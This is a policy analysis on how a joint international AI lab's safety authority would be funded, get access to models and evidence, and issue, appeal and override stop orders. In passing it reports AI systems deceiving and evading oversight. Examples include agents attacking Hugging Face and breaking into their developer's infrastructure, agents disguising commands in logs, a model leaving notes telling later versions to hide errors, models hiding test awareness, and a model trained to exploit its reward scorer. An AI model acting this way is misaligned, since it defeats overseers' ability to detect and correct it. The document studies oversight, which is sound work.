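### A quota of computing time

The safety authority could buy processor time elsewhere, but a lab may refuse to let its most dangerous model leave its own data centres. The authority therefore needs guaranteed time on machines there that can run the newest models. One percent of the processor time that member states may give EFAI, the new European lab, would be a million processor-hours a year, enough to keep about 114 processors running continuously.

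This steady ration would be too slow in an emergency. A test that needs 2,000 processors for a week uses 336,000 processor-hours, about a third of the yearly quota. On 114 processors it would take four months, if it could run on so few. The authority should be able to use its hours in bursts and displace the lab's own work at short notice. The lab could use the machines whenever the authority didn't need them, so the quota would waste very little.

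### Waste and an interest in growth

A ring-fenced budget can hide waste. The World Bank's Inspection Panel had $5.36 million and 10 open cases in the 2026 financial year, or more than $500,000 per case. The African Development Bank's equivalent had $0.9 million and 24 open cases, or less than $40,000 per case. The task force on the merger warns against relying on such per-case figures because the cases and the work they require differ. Half of the African bank's cases, for example, were only being monitored. Still, somebody should ask why the gap is so large, and a treaty that fixes the safety authority's share removes the usual occasion for asking. The lab could have an outside auditor publish a yearly report on the authority's spending. The council would take these reports into account only when it set the next multi-year budget.

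Funding the authority with a share of the lab's budget also gives it an interest in the lab's growth. Similarly, a UN General Assembly rule of thumb provides one auditor for every $100 million of peacekeeping spending. OIOS's income from peacekeeping grew from $2.2 million in 1994–95 to almost $49 million in 2010–11. The link to spending probably did little harm, because OIOS does not decide whether to send peacekeepers. But a safety authority with a veto could reduce its own funding by using it. If it refused a $2 billion training run and the lab's budget shrank by that amount, an authority with a 1 percent share would lose $20 million.

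A fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, would remove this incentive, but the authority would fall behind if the lab grew quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to base the share on the lab's average budget over the previous five years. The same refusal would then cost the authority only $4 million in the first year, rising to the full $20 million if the lab's budget stayed lower. To prevent that loss, the treaty could guarantee that the authority's budget would not fall for a set number of years after a refusal.

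## Access to models, training runs and staff

A ring-fenced budget lets a safety authority run its own tests, but only on what the lab shows it. If management leaves the worst test result out of a safety case, a seven-member board could unanimously approve a dangerous model, and requiring more votes would not help. Placing the burden of proof on the technical teams gives some protection, because the board can refuse an incomplete file if it notices that something is missing.

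### Seven levels of access

Outside testers usually start with access only to a model's answers and negotiate for anything more. The table begins with this access and shows what each further kind adds.

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Querying the model | How the model responds to requests |
| Reading its reasoning text | The steps it writes down before answering, including bad reasons for good answers |
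| Fine-tuning it | Abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove |
| Reading its weights and internal activity | Processes that the model does not put into words |
| Live training logs | When a behaviour first appeared and what the training rewarded, while the run can still be stopped |
| Incident records | What the model did outside tests, and how the lab responded |
| Staff interviews | Doubts that nobody wrote down, and records the authority did not know existed |

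Suppose a model refuses all 100 requests in a test to help break into a computer network. A board that could only query the model would see these refusals and miss the rest of the evidence. The model's reasoning text shows that it suspected a test in 30 cases, and its internal activity suggests that it recognized the test in most of the other 70 without writing this down. After brief fine-tuning, it stops refusing and proves to be a capable hacker. The training logs show that the refusals began only after the lab trained the model on very similar requests. According to the incident records, the model broke into a real network last month while doing something else. An engineer mentions that her team dropped a harder test because the model kept failing it.

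### Why a model's answers are not enough

In 2024 most outside testers could only query models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a paper from that year, argued that they needed more access. Testers who can see inside a model can calculate which change to a prompt will push it towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. With the developer's code, data and documents, they can also check how the developer reached its own conclusions. The paper proposed that testers work through a controlled interface or at a secure site, so that the weights never leave the developer.

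*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared audits done with different levels of access. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only query the model did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much the access helped, but the result supports the 2024 argument.

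Even full access to a finished model comes too late for dangers that arise during development, as the Hugging Face attack did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Testing the model would not reveal a gap in that coverage.

Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI, mentioned in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, showed that models may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. The article adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users. A model that learns to hide errors may learn to keep them out of its reasoning text too. Apollo's current project at OpenAI treats it as an open question whether reasoning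 about subversion would be detectable.

Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own work, including the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A safety authority with a veto would have that influence, but it would still need access.

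### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of an outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits in July and August, to study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. The team could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

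OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. It also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data, but it could request more datasets and received several.

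The selection of records affected what the team understood. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set. The researchers learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

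To check whether the records were complete, the team took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A safety authority could do the same with any two records that the lab keeps separately, since each can expose gaps in the other.

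Records can also be false. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some commands as others. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out forgeries that were harder to detect.

No team could read so much text in six days, so the researchers relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model gave a misleading analysis. The speed of the work also depended on OpenAI, which raised the team's usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (units of text) a minute. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all 20 times would take 54 hours at the original limit, longer than the two days OpenAI had first planned for the whole visit, and about five and a half hours at the final one.

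OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the engagement's terms in outline. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, of which OpenAI let METR publish 30. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

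METR's researchers acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An authority with a legal right to enter the lab would not have to worry about being invited back.

### Embedded evaluators

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that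 its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed models, claims and periods | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

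Transluce's full findings, including those it may not publish, will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A joint lab could use the same arrangement, because its safety authority needs the evidence much more than the public does.

The terms differ most on talking to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can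 say so.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. It may have had reasons unrelated to that role, but a dismissal like this could make colleagues more cautious about talking to outsiders.

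Financial and business ties also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and runs a joint business group with it.

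Governments also depend largely on the companies' goodwill for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British AI institutes as voluntary. The European Commission has a firmer right under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. A joint lab's treaty should go further and give the safety authority standing access, so it does not have to make a request and wait.

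### Staff who know something is wrong

Some information reaches the authority only if the staff volunteer it. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, each time computing power increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The threshold for reporting would be well below the one for stopping. Reports would go to the audit and risk-monitoring teams as well as to the project's leaders, so no single manager could suppress one.

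Technical disagreements would go through the dissent channel described earlier. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, the employee files a "differing professional opinion", which sets out the agency's position, the objection and the possible consequences. The employee proposes names for one of the three seats on the review panel, but a senior manager makes the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that its reactors should shut down until the operator proved they could withstand newly discovered earthquake faults. The managers whose position he was disputing heard his case. The agency disagreed with him and rejected his appeal in 2014. In a joint lab, the safety authority should make the final decision, unless the dispute is about its own work.

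The authority should also be able to get records without waiting for someone to come forward. US law gives inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, access to all records available to their agency. The FBI still withheld some material, arguing that other laws protected it, so in 2016 Congress made the right more explicit. A few department heads can block an inquiry for reasons such as national security, but Congress must then be told. Even strong rights to records are of little use to a watchdog who has been dismissed. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

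Whistleblowers in an international organization have even weaker protection. The organization is usually immune from suit in national courts, so staff who suffer retaliation must rely on its own ethics office and an administrative tribunal. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official, gave French authorities an internal report on soldiers' sexual abuse of children in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him the next year. A UN tribunal soon ordered it to lift the suspension, and an inquiry cleared him in January 2016, but he resigned a few months later.

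Hastings-Woodhouse proposes strengthening American whistleblower statutes, but these would probably not cover a joint lab's staff. A treaty could still adopt her proposed standard, which would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, even if the belief proves wrong. The treaty should also freeze any dismissal or transfer until an independent panel has heard the case, and require management to prove that it was not retaliating. Member states would have to promise the same protections to staff they lend to the lab.

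### Secrets the members keep from each other

Members may accept that the safety authority needs full access and still refuse to let a rival's nationals see the weights. But weights may be easier to protect than training methods. Nobody can memorize so large a file, and inspectors can analyse it on the lab's machines without taking a copy. An inspector might be able to explain a new training method in one conversation. Anthropic gives METR's staff wide access to its internal systems but keeps the architecture of its models from them.

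One solution is to give a few people security clearances that let them see everything. This is best for judging risk, because the same person can connect a strange test result with an entry in the training logs. The weakness is that when they leave, they take what they know with them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. A similar rule would be hard to apply to an evaluator who returns to a national intelligence service.

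On-site reading rooms keep material in the lab by having inspectors use the lab's devices and security staff check whatever the inspectors take out. This protects documents better than ideas, and whoever runs the room controls the pace of the work. The companies have also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators. In a joint lab, management would then learn which problems the inspectors had noticed, so any observer should come from the authority's security staff.

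If teams are split so that, for example, one member's nationals examine the weights and another's the logs, each group sees only part of the evidence. METR's investigation shows the risk. The researchers worked out what had happened by tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. If one team had held the messages and another the transcripts, neither could have made that connection.

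Splitting works better when the question is simple and known in advance. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed a device for checking nuclear warheads that would measure a sealed object and show only a green or red light, so inspectors would learn nothing about the design. A lab could similarly run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result, though the test would not find problems that nobody thought to look for.

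A joint lab would probably do best to let a small cleared group from at least three member states read all the evidence in a reading room. Other staff could see less. The group could also judge whether the lab was withholding too much from everyone else. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from its Opus 4.6 model, reading the full text and assessing the company's redactions.

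Some member will eventually refuse to show a record even to this group. The treaty could allow that on security grounds, provided the member tells the council and the authority treats the safety case as incomplete, so that the model does not pass the checkpoint.

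## How stop orders are overridden, appealed and expire

When the safety authority refuses to let a training run begin, the lab can dispute the refusal for weeks without much danger, because nothing has started. A stop order concerns a model that is already running. If it takes effect too late, it may be useless, and if it is mistaken, thousands of processors stand idle while people argue. The founding treaty should therefore settle in advance:

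1. who may issue a stop order
2. how much evidence they need
3. how soon the order binds
4. whether an appeal suspends it
5. who may override it, and by what vote
6. when it lapses
7. what the lab publishes about it.

Governments have had to answer most of these questions for mines, workplaces, drug trials and reactors.

### Four stop powers in current law

Under the Mine Act (Title 30 of the U.S. Code), a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger decides how far it extends and orders everyone out of that part of the mine except those needed to remove the danger. In Britain, an inspector can ban a dangerous workplace activity by serving a prohibition notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can delay or suspend a drug trial by imposing a clinical hold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally lets companies contest an order before it takes effect, but it can make the order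 "immediately effective" if safety requires it or the violation was deliberate.

| | Mine Act order | Prohibition notice | Clinical hold | Immediately effective nuclear order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | One inspector | One inspector | An FDA division director | The commission, usually through senior staff |
| Grounds | Imminent danger | In the inspector's opinion, a risk of serious personal injury | Unreasonable risk to patients, or too little information to judge the risk | Adequate evidence that safety requires it, or of a deliberate violation |
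| When it binds | At once | At once, or on a date in the notice | At once, even by telephone | At once |
| Does a challenge suspend it? | No | Only if the tribunal says so | No | No |
| Who hears the challenge | An independent review commission | An employment tribunal | More senior FDA officials | A presiding officer, but only the commission can put a decision to lift it into effect |
| When it ends | When an inspector finds the danger and its causes gone | When the employer has fixed the problem | When the FDA says the trial may proceed | When the commission lifts it or its term ends |
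| What the public sees | Orders since 2000, except those later annulled | Most notices, after about five weeks | Usually nothing from the FDA | The orders |

None of these orders expires just because a reviewer is slow. The Mine Act gives its orders the strongest protection, because it bars even the courts from suspending an imminent-danger order while they consider a challenge.

Under Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, an order giving an employer time to correct a breach. An employer who appeals against a prohibition notice must ask the tribunal to suspend it, and work may resume only once the tribunal agrees. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, warns its inspectors in *Notice of appeal* that the problem behind an improvement notice will persist during the appeal. That may be tolerable when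 the problem is poor record-keeping, but not when it is an unguarded machine. A joint lab could make the same distinction between an order to improve its documentation and an order to halt a run.

### How much evidence a stop needs

The British test is easy to meet. Compass Chambers' *Appeals Against Improvement and Prohibition Notices* points out that the inspector does not need to show that anyone has broken the law.

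The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more exact standard. Its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that staff need reliable and substantial evidence to make an order take effect immediately, but do not have to show that their case is more likely than not to be true. The recipient must first challenge the order with evidence that it rests on suspicion or error. The staff must then persuade the presiding officer that the order was justified. This prevents a company from delaying matters with a bare denial, without requiring it to prove its innocence.

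"Imminent danger" is harder to establish. In *Wyoming Fuel Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission annulled an order that an inspector had issued after a high methane reading. According to the decision, methane above 1.5% in the air returning from the workings requires the operator to withdraw miners and cut the power, but does not by itself prove an imminent danger. The mine therefore had both a fixed limit with an automatic consequence and an inspector's judgement for everything else. A lab could similarly pause a run automatically whenever a model tried to open an outside connection, and keep the stop order for dangers that nobody had foreseen.

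The Mine Act also has a slower procedure for conditions that may become an imminent danger and that existing technology cannot fix. The inspector gives notice, the government investigates and offers a public hearing, and it can then clear the area. This procedure suits some AI risks better than the emergency power does. If a lab's models were getting better at hiding their reasoning and no known method prevented it, the authority would have good grounds to halt that line of work, even though no single day would count as an emergency.

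### What the figures leave out

Inspectors use these powers often. HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) counts about 1,200 prohibition notices in the year to March 2025. The law firm DAC Beachcroft puts the previous year's figure at 1,800. The drop of a third might reflect safer workplaces, fewer visits or more reluctant inspectors, but the totals do not show which. *Your Health & Safety half-year roundup* (2025), from Citation, a company that sells safety advice, counts 475 in roughly the first half of 2025, which overlaps with HSE's year by three months. In the United States, Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reports that clinical holds had risen by 36% since 2014. Without the number of trials, this rise does not show whether the FDA became stricter.

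The error rate of these orders is much harder to find, partly because of how the agencies publish them. The *107(a) Orders Data Set* from MSHA, the US mine safety agency, gives issue and termination dates for imminent-danger orders since 2000 but leaves out those that were later annulled. MSHA's *By The Numbers FY 1978-2025* also excludes them from its yearly totals. According to Local Government Lawyer, HSE's public register lists notices that nobody appealed against. This is fair to companies that did nothing wrong, but it also removes inspectors' mistakes from the record. A joint lab should count every stop, including those that reviewers reject, so that its council can learn whether the authority's judgement is good.

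Individual cases show only that reviewers sometimes disagree with inspectors. In *Mr L Griffiths and Others v Northampton Borough Council* (2020), an employment tribunal cancelled the notices against two people by consent but dismissed a company's appeal.

In 2018, the UK Supreme Court decided that a tribunal hearing an appeal against a prohibition notice may consider evidence obtained after the notice was issued. An English court had ruled in another case that a tribunal could consider only evidence that the inspector had, or could reasonably have had, at the time. According to Burness Paull's *HSE v Chevron approach to enforcement notice appeals finally clarified*, the Supreme Court case concerned an offshore installation run by the oil company Chevron, which obtained test results many months after receiving a notice. A tribunal cancelled the notice because of those results, and HSE appealed.

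That is the right rule for an AI lab, provided everyone understands that a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the official was wrong. An official may be right to stop a run on Monday's evidence even if Friday's tests justify restarting it. If the lab treated every reversal as the official's error, officials would soon wait for proof before stopping a run, and might then act too late.

### A stop order in a joint lab

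Based on the legal models, a stop order could proceed in stages, needing more evidence and more people's agreement the longer it lasts. The time limits here are only examples.

1. One official of the safety authority can halt a run for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion. The order binds at once.
2. Three members of the authority's board decide within those 72 hours whether to renew the stop. They need adequate evidence of danger, or a specific gap in the evidence that the lab has not filled.
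3. The director can appeal to technical reviewers from outside the lab, who have 15 days to decide. The stop remains in force meanwhile.
4. The council can override the stop at any stage after the panel's decision, by two-thirds of all member states and with written reasons.

The first step is a short stop order that begins when a junior employee's one-hour emergency pause ends. Suspicion is enough to issue it because it is short, whereas the nuclear regulator's orders can last for years. The order should state what it covers, so that an official who suspects one model can stop it and its copies without shutting down every other run. Mine inspectors similarly mark out the dangerous area, and the FDA can impose a partial hold that lets some of a company's trials continue. The official should also let named staff examine the halted model, just as the Mine Act lets people stay to remove the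 danger.

The lab should have to supply the missing information at the second step, as at a checkpoint. A panel that had to prove danger within three days would often fail, even when its suspicion was correct. The FDA can pause a clinical trial when it has too little information to assess the risk.

Someone other than the official who issued a stop order should decide when it ends, because that person has no earlier decision to defend. In a case described by FMSHRC (2007), one mine inspector issued an imminent-danger order and another lifted it the next afternoon, after a survey of the ventilation. The case also shows that an order with no expiry date need not last long when the problem is easy to check.

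Fifteen days for an appeal is roughly what the nuclear regulator allows for a challenge to an order's immediate effect. Its staff have five days to answer, and the rules exclude the long exchange of documents that slows ordinary litigation. A full hearing can take far longer. In January 2006 the regulator barred David Geisen, a former employee at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from nuclear work for five years, accusing him of knowingly giving it false information. He did not use the fast procedure, and the agency's licensing board ruled in his favor only in August 2009, after he had served more than three and a half years of the ban. Part of the delay was due to a parallel criminal prosecution, in which a jury convicted him. Still, if a lab offered only a full hearing, a successful appeal would come long after the model was obsolete.

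The reviewers' decision on an ordinary stop could take effect without further approval. For the gravest dangers, the lab could follow the rule in *Orders*, from the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A presiding officer who finds an immediately effective order unjustified must refer that decision to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the order stays in force until the commission acts. In a joint lab, the board could have three days to accept the reviewers' decision or ask the council to decide. A mistaken reviewer would then be less able to release a dangerous model, but the authority would also get a second chance to defend its own mistake.

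Under the Mine Act, the miners' representative can ask the review commission to reinstate an order that the government has lifted. The right to appeal usually goes to whoever loses money from a stop, but the people exposed to the danger have at least as strong an interest in the decision. A joint lab could copy this rule by letting its staff, or any member state, appeal against a restart.

### What happens if nobody decides

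The council or a panel will eventually miss a deadline, so the treaty needs a default rule for whether a stop order lapses unless someone renews it or stays in force until someone lifts it.

Suppose the council must decide on 100 stops, 20 of which are justified. It misses its deadline on 30% of them, regardless of merit, and decides the rest correctly. The 30 undecided stops then include 6 that are justified and 24 that are not. Letting these stops lapse would allow 6 dangerous runs to resume, while keeping them in force would leave 24 safe runs halted.

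Letting stop orders lapse produces a quarter as many errors as letting them stand, but the errors differ in cost. If delaying a safe run costs $10 million, the 24 delays cost $240 million. The 6 dangerous runs would cost the same if each did $40 million of damage. With these numbers, a stop order should stand if releasing a dangerous run would do more than four times as much harm as delaying a safe one.

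A model that might at worst corrupt $5 million of the lab's own work is below that threshold, so the stop order on it could lapse. A model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage outside the lab has an expected cost of $100 million, well above it. The case for keeping a stop order in force is even stronger when the possible loss is irreversible and too large to express in dollars.

The 30% rate of missed deadlines affects how much the lab loses but not this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. If the council missed only 5% of its deadlines, either 1 dangerous run would resume if stops expired, or 4 safe ones would wait if they stood. The break-even point depends on the share of stops that are justified. If only 5% were, releasing a dangerous run would have to do 19 times as much harm as delaying a safe one before a standing stop was worthwhile. If half were, the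 two errors would be equally common, and the better default would be the one that avoided the more harmful error.

The example also assumes that deadlines are missed at random. In a council of rival states, a government that prefers the default outcome can prevent a decision by staying away from the meeting or asking for another report. This benefits the state that wants the model soonest if stop orders lapse at the deadline, or a state that wants to slow the lab down if they stay in force.

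The Security Council used a default in this way in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, which would let the sanctions return. When Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, Russia and China objected but could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The drafters had chosen this default because they expected the Council to be divided.

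If the FDA does not respond in time, a new drug trial can start, but a trial on hold stays stopped. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) explains that a company may start a trial 30 days after the agency receives its application, unless the agency objects. If the agency imposes a hold and the company then addresses every problem in the hold letter, the FDA has 30 days to answer in writing, a deadline that Congress put into law in 1997, according to FDA (1998). If the staff miss it, the hold remains, but they must contact the company, discuss their progress and record the reason for the delay.

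This deadline puts pressure on the regulator without endangering patients. Its weak point is that the 30 days begin only when the FDA considers the answer complete. An obstructive authority in a joint lab could keep finding something missing. It should have to list every gap at the start and be allowed to add more only because of new evidence.

A joint lab should probably let the official's 72-hour stop lapse unless the panel renews it, and let a renewed stop stand until somebody lifts it. This prevents one person from halting a project indefinitely, and a divided council from releasing a model by failing to vote. A panel of three on call should rarely miss its deadline. If a model might escape or its weights might leave the lab, even the first stop should stand until the panel has met. The board should also review every standing stop each month, with the lab's losses so far listed next to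 the evidence of danger, so that nobody forgets the 24 safe runs.

### The council's override

The owners of a mine, factory or reactor cannot vote to set aside a stop order in any of the four models. The member states of a joint lab could, because they own the lab and also sit on its council. British law has had a similar difficulty with government workplaces. The 1974 Act's provisions on prohibition notices do not bind the Crown, which includes central government departments, so HSE can serve those departments only with "Crown notices", which have no legal force.

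There are good reasons to allow an override anyway. A stop may rest on a mistake that the authority refuses to admit, or a lagging member may have captured the panel. Halting a model can also be dangerous if, for example, hospitals or a cyber defence team depend on it. And if governments had no lawful way to restart a project they considered vital, they might ignore the order or leave the lab. An override that they use once every several years may therefore protect the authority's other decisions.

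Overriding stop orders is the easiest way to sideline the authority. Suppose the authority issues 20 stops in a year and the council overrides 15 of them. Its officials will conclude that most stops are not worth the trouble. The next year they issue three, all in cases so obvious that nobody objects, and the council overrides none. The override rate has fallen from 75% to zero even though the authority has become nearly irrelevant. The lab should therefore track the number of stops as well as the share overridden.

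Several rules would keep the override exceptional. It should need the votes of two-thirds of all member states, like the removal of a board member. If one state holds most of the votes, as the United States would under Forethought's plan, the treaty should count states as well as voting shares. The council should hear the authority before voting. It should also respond in writing to the evidence of danger and explain whether it thinks the authority is mistaken or accepts the risk for some benefit. Each override should apply to one run and one set of facts. The authority can issue a new stop if new evidence appears, but cannot reissue the old one on the same evidence.

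The council or the director might also get around a stop order without formally overriding it. They could waive the requirement that the model had failed, or call the restarted run a new project. The treaty should treat any decision that lets a stopped activity continue as an override.

Publishing overrides makes it harder for the council to sideline the safety authority, because other governments and the public can see a pattern that separate secret votes would hide. It also makes an honest override more credible, because the council has explained its reasons. But ministers who must put their names to a restart may refuse to correct even an obvious mistake, for fear of being blamed if anything goes wrong. Publishing the losses caused by the stop, and how each overridden run turned out, would give them some protection when they are right.

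Publicity can also hurt the organization being stopped. WorkNest's *Appealing against an enforcement notice* describes a case in which the High Court in London thought inspectors should serve prohibition notices only when clearly needed, partly because publication can damage a business. The Court of Appeal later restored the tribunal's decision to uphold the notice. HSE waits about five weeks before publishing a notice, which leaves time for an appeal. Wigan Council's *Appealing against a Notice* explains that under British law an employer must appeal within 21 days. A joint lab could tell all member states about a stop or an override immediately and tell the public five weeks later, leaving out technical details that would help somebody copy a dangerous model.

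If overrides become public and embarrassing, governments and managers will prefer to persuade the authority to withdraw a stop before the council votes. New tests will justify some withdrawals, but the authority will make others under pressure from ministers. It should therefore record the evidence for each withdrawal and everyone who asked for it, and publish the number of withdrawals next to the number of overrides.

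## Whether a body with a veto would stop too much

Critics of a veto expect the safety authority to refuse too often, because people would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but seldom for a benefit it had delayed. Their best evidence comes from the FDA, which has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it in the United States.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a book review by a former FDA official, describes the same lopsided incentive at the FDA. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) uses the term "invisible graveyard" for the patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, from another site that campaigns for faster approval, adds that wrong refusals do not correct themselves. The FDA can withdraw a drug after it harms patients, but a good drug that nobody can buy produces no evidence that it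 was good.

### How blame moves the threshold

Let p be the probability that a training run causes serious harm, L the loss if it does, and C the loss from delaying the run. The expected loss is pL from going ahead and C from blocking, so society should block the run when p is greater than C/L. The people who decide may feel only part of each loss. If they feel a share a of L and a share b of C, they compare apL with bC and block the run when p is greater than bC/(aL).

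Suppose the delay costs 1 and the loss would be 100.

| Who decides | Share of the loss felt | Share of the delay felt | Blocks when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | All | All | 1% |
| A safety body that fears blame | All | A tenth | 0.1% |
| A manager with a deadline | A tenth | All | 10% |

Both biases move the threshold by a factor of ten, but the resulting losses differ. If the safety body blocks a run with a 0.5% risk, it loses 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5. If the manager allows a run with a 5% risk, he accepts an expected loss of 5 to avoid losing 1, for a net loss of 4, eight times as much. Overcaution would still do more damage overall if the lab had more than eight runs with a 0.5% risk for each run with a 5% risk, and nobody knows that ratio for frontier models.

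An overcautious board can become too lax when the possible loss is extreme, because a board member can lose her job and reputation only once. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and the worst accident would do 10,000, but the board feels only a tenth of the harm from delay and at most 100 units of the harm from an accident. It should block when the chance of that accident exceeds 0.01%, but it would block only above 0.1%. The board would therefore accept ten times too much risk of a catastrophe, even though it is ten times too cautious about ordinary accidents.

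The formula also assumes a single decision, although a regulator can wait and learn more. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that guards its reputation for protecting consumers and treats approval as practically irreversible. Such a regulator keeps waiting even after a product's apparent danger has fallen below the benefit of approving it, as long as new information is worth the delay.

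That can be the right policy for society too, so some of what looks like overcaution is sensible. In the example, a run with a 0.8% risk should go ahead if the choice is now or never. But if a test would reliably show whether the run is dangerous, and the delay would cause a loss of 0.2, the average loss from testing first is about 0.21, compared with 0.8 from going ahead without the test.

### Evidence from drug approval

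Until 1962 the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and only if the company had not shown that it was safe. Congress then removed the time limit, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. New chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before, fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how much of this drop the law had caused. He used figures for 1948–62 to estimate how the flow of new drugs depended on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. Projecting this forward, he estimated that there would have been about 41 new drugs a year without the law. He then compared what patients lost by not having the missing drugs with what they saved by buying fewer ineffective ones. He found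 a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

His projection rests on only 15 yearly observations, and drug discovery might have become harder for other reasons. He cites a comparison with Britain that partly addresses this. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. A bigger limitation is that the paper leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, including any injuries the law prevented.

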